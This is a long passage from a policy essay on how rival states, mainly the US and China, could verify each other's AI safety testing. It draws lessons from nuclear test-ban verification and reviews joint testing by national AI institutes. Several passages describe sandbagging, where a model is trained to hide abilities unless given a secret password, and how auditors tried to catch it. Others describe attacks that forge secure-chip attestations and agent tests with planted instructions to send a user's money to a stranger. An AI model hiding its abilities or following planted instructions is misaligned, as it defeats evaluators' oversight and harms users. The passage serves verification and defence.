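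The cables were a security risk because they could pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and a detailed analysis of that pulse would reveal the bomb's design. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, said in 1988 that American engineers had built CORRTEX so that it could not record this information, and that Washington could insist that Soviet equipment have the same limit. The Soviet technical chief, Viktor Mikhailov, nevertheless brought to Nevada two oscilloscopes fast enough to capture classified details. An American colleague thought he wanted to show off Soviet technology. Specialists from both countries then spent much of the next two years designing devices to keep secrets out of the cables.

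The Nevada result was awkward for Washington. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, the American method, CORRTEX, put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while readings from distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. American officials said the test was clearly legal, and they may well have been right, because a 140-kiloton test could produce such CORRTEX readings within the method's claimed error. If a Soviet test had produced the same reading a few years earlier, Washington might have called it another violation.

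Each side had now measured a test at the other's site and could use the result to correct its seismic formula. Soviet specialists had also seen that foreigners could measure a bomb at close range without learning how it worked. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* records that Mikhailov thought the personal contact with American physicists mattered more than any of the procedures.

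### From the experiment to the treaty

In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union added a protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield with cables, seismic stations or both. For any test planned above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site. Visitors could measure the outside of the container that held the bomb but not look inside. They had to give their hosts a copy of their survey data, and enough detail about their recording format and software for the hosts to read any digital recordings. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it took effect on 11 December.

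Sources disagree about how much of this the experiment achieved. Arms Control Wonk (2018) credits it with correcting mistaken beliefs about Soviet cheating. Van der Vink and Paine reply, in effect, that the evidence was already available. Several reviews had found no technical basis for the accusations, and the White House had rejected a plan for 12 American seismic stations on Soviet soil while complaining that it lacked Soviet data. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues liked CORRTEX because it was useless for policing a complete test ban, so spending time on it delayed such a ban.

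Both accounts are plausible. The experiment gave a government that had decided to ratify a technical reason to do so, but a government that doesn't want an agreement can always ask for a more accurate check. Rivals negotiating over AI should therefore agree on how much error to accept, and on what to publish, before anyone has a result to argue about. Moscow had given Washington the yields of five earlier Soviet tests and had reportedly consented to their release, but Washington refused to release them, so outside scientists could not use them to check the official estimates.

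### Information barriers

A warhead in a closed container is harder to check than a yield, which is a single number, because a detector good enough to identify the warhead also records details of its design. In the 1989 Black Sea Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured the radiation from a warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser. The instrument confirmed that the warhead was there, but the readings also contained information about its materials that a military would normally keep secret. The experiment was one of two unofficial projects led by Thomas Cochran and Yevgeny Velikhov. Cochran discusses how the projects began with Hughes in *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*.

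An information barrier is a device or procedure that reports an agreed result of a measurement and hides the data behind it. The best-known designs came from the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996 so that the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in a secret shape. The inspector's instrument would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the mixture of isotopes was the kind used in weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Radiation detectors sent data to a computer inside a sealed box, and the inspector saw only lights that showed pass or fail.

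The partners held 98 joint events over six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference summary. American, Russian and IAEA specialists jointly described the design in a public paper, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001). Political support ended in 2002, before the system came into use, but scientists demonstrated a working prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement the partners drafted could still serve as a basis for new ones.

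Britain and Norway began similar work in 2007. Norway has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, so both partners had a legal duty to keep its inspectors from learning how to make one. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played the nuclear power and Britons played the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt standing in for the plutonium. The partners also designed an information barrier and kept its electronics simple so that each could examine every part.

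In a warhead inspection, the host fears that the measuring box secretly stores its readings for the inspector to take home, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a green light for an empty container. Each side has reason to distrust the box if the other handled it last, and once it has measured a real warhead, the host will not let it leave. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, lists instrument authentication among the problems that the initiative left unresolved.

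Choosing equipment at random makes it harder for the host to cheat. Suppose the host builds ten identical boxes and rigs three of them. The inspector randomly picks five to take home and dismantle, then one of the remaining five for the real measurement. The inspector would miss all three rigged boxes only about 8% of the time, and a rigged box would go undetected and be used in the measurement only 5% of the time. This works only if dismantling a box reveals the trick, and a modern chip has billions of parts in which to hide one. Researchers at Princeton therefore built an information barrier around a processor from 1975, which has only a few thousand transistors and whose makers could not have planned to cheat a future inspector.

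No such device offers certainty. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that inspectors may be able to spot a fake weapon fairly reliably, but that proving a weapon genuine could mean opening it and revealing its design. If states refuse to allow that, some doubt remains.

### Sensors that everyone can read

States found a way to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests without visiting each other's test sites. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world, of which about 300 are working. The stations detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Each station signs its data electronically so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. A centre in Vienna collects the readings and passes them to every member state, and each government draws its own conclusions.

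The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the first, in 2006, which was probably below one kilotonne. It did so even though the treaty has never come into force. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* notes. Inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until enough states ratify it.

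A weakness of shared sensors is that the host can switch them off. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile range killed at least five people, and within days four Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. Russia said sharing the data was voluntary. Stations in other countries could partly fill the gap because wind carries radioactive particles across borders.

Outsiders can detect very little of an AI laboratory's work in the same way. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and a power company can measure its electricity use, but neither method shows whether a model passed a safety test. Once a developer sells access to a model, though, any government can question it from abroad. Rivals can therefore check each other's released models fairly well, and need special arrangements mainly for unreleased models, internal versions without safeguards, and tests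 whose questions are secret.

### Running the test inside a sealed chip

Some modern processors have a protected area, called a secure enclave, that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. It could serve as an information barrier for AI. A developer and a foreign institute would first inspect the program that runs the test. The developer would then send its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the institute would send its encrypted questions. The enclave would decrypt both, run the program, release only the score and erase the rest. The chip would also sign a statement of which program it ran, using a key that the manufacturer built in.

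Such checks work on a small scale. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried the idea with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one. In 2025 researchers at Cambridge described a system called Attestable Audits, which ran standard test questions on a small version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. In 2024 the company Phala found that the enclave protection on Nvidia's H100 chip usually slowed language models by less than 7%.

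The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025 American academics showed that equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the secret signing keys of Intel and AMD processors. With those keys they could forge the signed statements, including those used to verify Nvidia's protected AI chips. Manufacturers generally do not promise to resist these attacks, because an ordinary customer's cloud provider is unlikely to attempt them. But a state that wanted to fake a safety test would have the server, time and engineers to carry out such an attack.

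The machine could be kept in a neutral country, with guards from both sides, but then the developer would have to send its encrypted weights abroad and trust the enclave to protect them. China also has the problem Pakistan had with American locks for its weapons. The signing keys come from American companies, and even if Chinese experts took apart a chip with tens of billions of transistors, they could not be sure they had found everything hidden in it.

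### Cryptographic proof that a model gave an answer

Mathematics can replace some of the trust in the chip. A developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that ties the developer to them without revealing them. When the model later answers a question, the developer produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produced that answer and discloses nothing else about them. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes the same tools for arms control. Each warhead would have a chain of commitments recording its movements, and a state could prove that it had obeyed the treaty's rules without revealing classified details.

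For AI, the obstacle is computing time. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Another system, zkGPT, took less than 25 seconds in 2025, but for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. At 15 minutes per answer, a test of 1,000 questions would take more than ten days on one machine. If the time grows in proportion to size, a model 100 times larger would need about a day for each answer.

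Checking only a sample would save time. The developer would commit to all 1,000 answers before the foreign institute chose 60 at random and asked for proofs of those. If the developer knew in advance which answers the institute would pick, it could cheat on the others. The proofs for the 13-billion-weight model would take 15 hours instead of ten days, and if the developer had secretly used a different model for 5% of the answers, the institute would catch it about 95% of the time.

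Forging a sound proof should be practically impossible, which makes this the strongest of the AI methods against a cheat who controls the hardware. But a proof is only as secure as its cryptography. Several of these systems, like the signatures on secure chips, depend on elliptic curves, which the weaknesses announced in December 2026 may affect. A forged proof would look exactly like a real one. Designers can switch to other mathematics, though this usually makes the proofs longer.

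### Sending in a tester

The oldest method is to let an outsider run the test. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors, ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Each sent its questions through the other's normal service, so neither had to hand over model weights. The work took staff time but no new technology. However, both companies were American and had agreed to the tests. Each also had to show the other its questions, which a weapons laboratory would not do for a rival state.

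A neutral institute could hold the secret questions and test both sides' models, much as the IAEA was to do with plutonium. It would need staff whom both governments trust and who are skilled enough to notice a trick. The outside auditors that six American companies have promised to hire will not fill this role between states, because each company chooses its own auditors.

The hardest trick to detect is training a model to perform badly on purpose. A developer could train its model to fail at weapons questions unless the prompt contains a secret password, then present the poor score as evidence of safety. In December 2025, researchers at the British institute and elsewhere reported on a game that tested whether auditors could detect this. One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and the other team tried to identify those models. Questioning the models wasn't reliable,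 because a good imitation of a weaker model fooled the auditors. Examining the models' internals worked somewhat better but produced false alarms. The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct example of the task, which restored the hidden ability, but models that had no hidden ability sometimes improved too.

Training the model is the best defence against a dishonest developer, but it also requires the most access, because the tester needs either the weights or a service that alters them on request. The tester might be able to train the model inside an enclave without seeing the weights, but this would combine two methods that researchers have so far mostly tried separately and on small models.

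| What the other state wants to know | Secure chip | Cryptographic proof | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the stated model give these answers? | Yes, if nobody has tampered with the chip | Yes | Only if the tester controls the machine |
| Do customers get the same model? | Only with spot checks on the public service | Only with spot checks on the public service | Only with spot checks on the public service |
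| Had the model trained on the questions? | Unlikely if they were new and stayed sealed | No answer | Unlikely if they were new |
| Was the model hiding an ability? | No answer | No answer | Partly, with access to train it |

A valid proof can still mislead, because it shows only that a particular model gave a particular answer. It doesn't establish whether that answer predicts how the model will behave elsewhere.

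### Checking the chips instead of the model

Proposals to limit the computing power used for training are a closer parallel to the 150-kilotonne limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². To prevent secret runs, the agreement would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings.

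Inspectors would have to tell whether the chips in a building were training a new model or running an existing one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return an answer in time may be running a computation its owner has not declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Scher and colleagues eventually want tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips, but expect that inspectors will at first need continuous physical access. They list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks.

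Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so the same number of operations produces a stronger model each year. Two states could therefore measure the computation behind a model exactly and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

### Whether rivals can safely build the checks together

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification among the safest subjects for joint research, partly because checking a model does not improve it. Experience with nuclear verification suggests another reason: the partners have to show each other how the measuring device works anyway, or neither will trust its results. They can also practise on something harmless, as Britain and Norway did with cobalt. For AI, they could use an open-weight model.

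The main objection is that a partner who helps to build a check also learns how to beat it. Engineers who have spent a year on a secure chip will know which attacks it fails to resist. An intelligence agency that already knew how to break the chip would have a strong reason to recommend it. Inspecting the other side can also reveal how good one's own instruments are, and the United States kept the exact constants in its seismic formula secret.

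It makes more sense to develop the tools in public, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, than in secret, because a determined state will look for flaws whether or not it has helped with the design. Only what changes with each inspection should be secret, such as which answers or boxes the inspector will choose. Academics found and published the $1,000 attack, so designers can work on a remedy before a treaty depends on the chip. The partners can also avoid relying on one device. In 1988 each country brought its own instruments, so a flaw known to only one side could not have spoiled both measurements.

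Export rules may be a bigger obstacle than the loss of secrets. In 1979 the United States offered to set up a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States tightened its controls on technology and decided it could not supply the equipment. It now restricts exports to China of the AI chips with the best-developed protection, so American officials would probably have to approve an exception before engineers from the two countries could take one apart together.

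## Arrangements for combining national research

American and Chinese engineers have no official body in which to build such checks together. The Network, the largest arrangement for combining the work of national institutes, has ten members, not including China. Scientists from both countries meet in other settings, but they cannot commit their governments. Several researchers have therefore proposed new arrangements, from a group of public laboratories to a treaty that would halt the most dangerous work.

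### From Seoul to a change of name

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. China had signed the declaration of the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, but did not sign this statement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are not members. Kenya joined without having signed it.

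After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped the word "safety" from the Network's name and made Britain its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already dropped the word from the names of their own institutes. The Network had worked mainly on how to measure AI systems from the beginning, so the new name describes its work more accurately, even if the change may look like a retreat.

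China's absence is unlikely to be temporary. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre takes part partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Washington could hardly pursue those aims there if China were a member.

### Four joint tests

The Network has run three joint tests, and Singapore and South Korea ran a fourth by themselves in 2026.

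| Test | Models | Tasks | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | 73% to 83% on the same reading test |
| Multilingual, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | 85% and 74% acceptable answers |
| Agents, 2025 | Two unnamed agents, and two unnamed models for hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking puzzles | 46% and 23% pass rates for fraud and leaks |
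| Singapore and South Korea, 2026 | Three unnamed agents | 12 office and personal tasks | 15% to 58% of runs fully correct and safe |

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same public test questions to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On school mathematics, the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three teams exchanged code and output logs to find out why the scores differed. Their programs extracted the model's answers differently and allowed it different amounts of text for its reasoning. After the teams corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

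The reading test measured how often the model made up answers to questions that the text did not answer. The Americans scored the model at 82.7%, the Singaporeans at 77.5% and the British at 73.3%. The gap came from the instructions this time, not from a mistake, although a reader who saw only the scores might think the institutes had tested different models. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and had told the model to reason step by step, while the others gave it basic instructions. The American figure therefore better shows what the model can do with help, while the British one better shows how it responds to a simple request.

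Singapore led the second test, which asked whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models tested stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results in every language. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

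Native speakers and a third AI model acting as a judge graded the answers. The judge disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers because they began with a warning, even if harmful advice followed. In one case, the tested model warned a user about the legal issues of running a DNA test on another person's hair but also explained what the test would require. The judge rated this answer acceptable, but the human annotator did not.

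Human graders also had to deal with differences between countries. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but Canadian staff noted that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. An answer that helps the user copy it could be a failure in one country and acceptable in another. Better translations cannot remove such differences, so national institutes have to report which country's law they applied.

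### Testing agents together

The third test moved from conversation to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two agents attempted 156 tasks in each language. Some requests were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. On average, human annotators passed 46% of one agent's runs and 23% of the other's.

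Those pass rates are lower than in the multilingual test, but an agent could fail without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The results are also harder to interpret because the AI judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of runs, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though they were stricter in Mandarin.

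Britain led a second part of the exercise, on hacking. British, Australian and EU staff ran two open models on two public collections of puzzles, changing one setting at a time. The choice of collection affected the success rate most. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes, and running each puzzle ten times instead of five did little to make the results more certain. These findings can help a small institute avoid paying for computation that adds little.

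The two official accounts of the hacking tests contradict each other on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues report that high temperatures hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports the opposite. Seah and colleagues' longer account is probably right, because it explains how Model F's other settings limited the randomness. Outsiders can't rerun the test to check because neither account names the models.

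The United States is not listed as a participant in either the multilingual or the agent test, but the hacking team used software that the American centre had written and published.

Singapore and South Korea then tested how closely two institutes could match each other's results. They agreed on the tasks, agents, scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own software to run the tests. In one task, an assistant had to send an outside company a summary of a meeting without revealing that its employer was considering suing that company. The joint test scored correctness and safety separately, unlike the Network's agent test. This mattered because in Singapore's runs of another task, two of the agents always gave a customer all the help required but never handled the company's information entirely safely.

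Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that Singapore's and South Korea's scores still differed. On the six tasks that Singapore had designed, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of South Korea's. Each country did 60 runs, and if the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 100 times. Of the three agents, Model B completed those tasks correctly most often in Singapore's runs and least often in South Korea's. A possible reason is that in South Korea's runs the agents had to decide when to question the simulated user, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user.

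Both institutes found that Model B was the safest of the three. Each could have relied on the other for that finding but not for exact scores, even though they had agreed on almost everything in advance. If rival states set a threshold in an agreement, such as a rule that a model must pass 90% of a safety test, they would therefore need to specify the testing software as well as the questions.

### What the members share

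The members mostly share methods. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, including that testers should state the purpose of a test and report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share and what to withhold as one of the questions the members had not settled.

In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises testers to divide their questions into three sets: a few for trying things out, most of the rest for adjusting the prompts, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Otherwise, a tester could adjust the prompts to suit the same questions used for the final score, which would inflate it. The guide also recommends keeping complete logs and recording the model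 version, the company that ran it, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. An institute that followed this advice would produce records that others could combine with their own.

The guide covers only automated tests, mainly of what models can do. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. It also does not explain how to interpret results. It would not cover the British exercise that same month in which agents attacked real targets. The members intend to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

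Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish as much as they can about a test's purpose and method, but to withhold weapons and hacking data and details of successful jailbreaks. This is close to Thurnherr's tiers.

The members publish little that would help anyone choose between models. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested but did not say which got which score, and the later reports do not name the models at all. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, could not use these reports to find out which agent leaked the least data. The institutes may know the names and discuss them privately. However, they have announced no duty to warn each other of incidents, and they do some of their more sensitive work in pairs, as when the British and American centres tested Kimi K3's hacking ability.

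China can read everything the Network publishes, but it has no access to the private exchange of code and logs through which Singapore found the cause of its low score in 2024. Members, in turn, have no Chinese colleagues to ask when a Chinese model behaves strangely in a test. Members would share less with the whole group if it included a rival, so admitting China would probably not give them the full benefit. A separate forum for low-risk work would make more sense than making China the eleventh member.

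### Channels between scientists

Chinese and American scientists both contribute to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of published research chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The governments that met at Bletchley Park commissioned it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated people to its advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026, without American backing. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, but it covers only published work, so it cannot pass on a finding that a state has kept secret.

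The Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities. Singapore's government brought scientists together to write the first version in April 2025 and the second in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second version (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), including staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part, but the list of contributors includes nobody from the American centre, then called CAISI. Singapore, a member of the Network, has thus given other members' staff a way to work with Chinese laboratories.

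The 2025 version divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth subject, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because they had concluded from the growing number of incidents that prevention was not enough. They describe the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, since nobody can recall the weights once they are public. They also argue that sharing much of what researchers learn about managing risk would benefit every country "at little to no competitive cost".

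That claim is too broad. It may hold for filters that remove child abuse images from training data, one of the document's examples, but some safety methods, such as RLHF, have had considerable commercial value. Agreeing on research topics also requires a laboratory to give up much less than releasing results does, so the Consensus is a form of coordination rather than collaboration.

Bengio and colleagues say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, some of the benefit of sharing would come from spreading ordinary precautions that involve no secrets. A companion document on agents lists ten such principles, including giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure that someone can interrupt it. The document draws on official guidance from China, the EU, Singapore and the United States.

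The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller meetings, mainly of senior Chinese and Western scientists. The participants have met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September they called on governments to fund independent research into safety and verification.

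Four of the scientists who convened those meetings, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Because the bodies' statements come partly from the same people, a government should not count them as independent opinions when they agree. The dialogues have produced fewer practical results than the unofficial American–Soviet projects of the 1980s, which put a radiation detector next to a real warhead. American and Chinese laboratories could take a comparable step by jointly testing an open-weight model, which would not require either side to reveal a secret model.

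Joint research papers go further than statements because the researchers exchange methods and results. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that American and Chinese researchers wrote about four times as many AI papers together in 2021 as in 2010. Their total was about two and a half times that of Britain and China, the next most productive pair. But it grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest growth since 2010. These figures cover all AI research. By one Georgetown University estimate, safety made up about 2% of AI papers between 2017 and 2022. A count of joint safety papers would depend heavily on the definition of safety research, since researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the original paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback qualifies.

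Joint papers also benefit from the exemption for open research in American export rules, but some of the best-known contain no experiments. In May 2024, for example, American, Chinese and other scientists published an article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, which was mainly an appeal to governments and companies.

### Three proposals

None of these arrangements gives the participating states a common budget, a shared laboratory or a place to store results they do not want to publish. Three proposals would go further, and the table compares them on four questions. The answers for the two laboratory proposals are partly inferences from how such bodies would have to work, because their supporters have not settled every detail.

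| Question | Network of public laboratories | One international laboratory | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the results? | Each laboratory, which shares them with the others | The laboratory, on behalf of its members | Each state; a joint technical body coordinates the checks |
| Who may be refused? | Any country the founders distrust | Any country the members vote to exclude | Nobody in principle; states that stay out face pressure to join |
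| How would anyone detect cheating? | Visits and repeated experiments | Mixed teams inside the laboratory, but little outside it | Chip inspections, interviews and whistleblowers |
| What if a major power leaves? | The others keep their copies | It depends on where the computers are | The limits might collapse |

### A network of public laboratories

In the *Journal of Democracy* in October 2023, Bengio proposed that governments fund a network of nonprofit laboratories in several countries. The laboratories would study how to make AI safe and how to defend against systems that escape human control. He preferred several laboratories to one because a single laboratory could fail or come under one government's control. The existing Network could supply some members, but it would need a common research budget and rules for keeping shared secrets.

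This design is most resilient to a member leaving. If the United States left, the remaining laboratories would still have their staff and copies of earlier results, though they would lose access to American work and perhaps to American models. The design is less resilient to a member that secretly withholds its best findings, because the others would not know that anything was missing. Regular visits, like those nuclear operators make to each other's plants, would help, because a visiting researcher may notice that half a team is working on a project that appears in no report.

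The most serious danger is a leak. Defensive research would produce many attack recipes, and a shared secret is no safer than the least secure laboratory that holds it. If each laboratory has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year, the annual risk is 2% for a recipe held by one laboratory and almost 10% for a recipe held by five.

Supporters could reply that only one or two laboratories need to hold the details of an attack, while all of them receive the defence, as with the filter in the data-poisoning example. This would reduce the risk of a leak but make some members dependent on a partner that might withdraw, a dependence Bengio wanted to avoid. The network would therefore suit close allies better than rivals, unless rivals joined only for work they were willing to publish.

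### A single international laboratory

Other researchers want governments to build one laboratory together, often calling it a "CERN for AI". Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. In one version of the proposal, the AI laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. In a more modest version, which Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and others described in 2023, it would do only safety research and would need access to models that companies had built.

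Mixed teams would make it hard to hide work inside the laboratory, because researchers from every member state would use the same computers. They would also pass on know-how that reports don't contain. But a member could still run a secret programme at home using ideas from the shared laboratory, and the laboratory's own rules would not reveal it. Only the version that bans advanced AI outside the laboratory addresses this, and it would need the same inspections as a treaty.

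After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's members decided to end cooperation with Russia, a large partner that had never been a full member. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their place in CERN's experiments in late 2024, but the experiments continued. A joint AI laboratory might find it harder to recover if the departing state housed its computers, because that state could keep the machines and any model weights stored on them. The members could reduce this risk by choosing a small neutral host and encrypting the weights with keys held by several states, although a chip with a hidden weakness would defeat the encryption.

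Discoveries at CERN such as the Higgs boson have no commercial or military use, so its members lost nothing by publishing them. The members of a joint AI safety laboratory would argue over every valuable finding. The fusion project ITER is a closer comparison, because fusion energy could be worth a great deal and the project's members include China, Russia, the United States and the EU. The United States left in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003, and the members have kept working together through the war in Ukraine. However, they signed their agreement in 2006 and do not expect to begin research operations until 2034. If an AI safety laboratory took even three years to open, developers would already have replaced the models it was set up to study.

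Supporters can answer much of this criticism by narrowing the laboratory's task. A laboratory that studied only verification tools and open-weight models could publish nearly everything, and it could rent computers instead of waiting years for a new building. But it would not see the companies' unreleased models, where new dangers appear first. Ho and his colleagues also warned that such a laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. Because qualified people are so few, the laboratory might do better to invite researchers for six months at a time than to hire them permanently.

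### A treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is mainly a plan to stop dangerous research until safety research has caught up. The United States and China would lead an executive council, which other important states could join later, and a technical body would coordinate the limits on training and the inspection of chips. This proposal would create the strongest need to share safety research. The halt could last for decades, and one suggested condition for ending it is that researchers have a record of several years of solving problems in aligning AI (making it pursue the goals people intend). American and Chinese officials would both have to believe that record, so each side's researchers would have to show the other their results.

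Scher and colleagues think that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, another country might catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state to join the halt. Members would offer hesitant states security and access to permitted AI services, and would use export controls and sanctions against states that refused. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members might take stronger action to disrupt its work.

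Inspectors would look for secret projects as well as secret chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in permitted training runs, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

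That ban on research is the biggest problem for anyone who wants more safety work. A researcher who discovered another method that, like RLHF, improved both safety and usefulness might have broken the treaty, and a cautious laboratory might avoid the subject. Officials who wanted to protect a national industry could also call a rival's safety project forbidden capability research.

Scher and colleagues regret the ban but argue that limits on computing power would soon fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, the most the agreement would allow, could be matched in just over four years with fewer than 10²², which is below the level at which the agreement requires any monitoring. A single discovery can also cut the computation needed suddenly.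 The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much as two ordinary years of progress.

This is a good argument for restricting some research if the aim is to prevent superintelligence for decades, but it doesn't establish who should decide which safety projects are allowed. The council could publish a list of approved subjects, such as testing existing models and building verification devices, and let researchers from both countries work on them openly. A panel with American and Chinese members could rule on any other project, though each side would then see the other's research plans.

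The treaty is also the proposal most vulnerable to a member leaving. When North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the other members kept their commitments, and North Korea tested a bomb less than four years later. If the United States or China left an AI treaty, the other would have little reason to keep its own limits, and no group of states could easily force either to return. The draft would let countries keep their AI chips so that people could continue using existing AI services. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that broke the agreement might therefore be able to build superintelligence quickly. If the members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they would lose the benefits of AI in the meantime.

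Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign their agreement, and suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November 2026 would fit that first stage. The two governments could start with the Network's guide to best practice, which China can already read, and the exchange would not require a research ban or a new laboratory.
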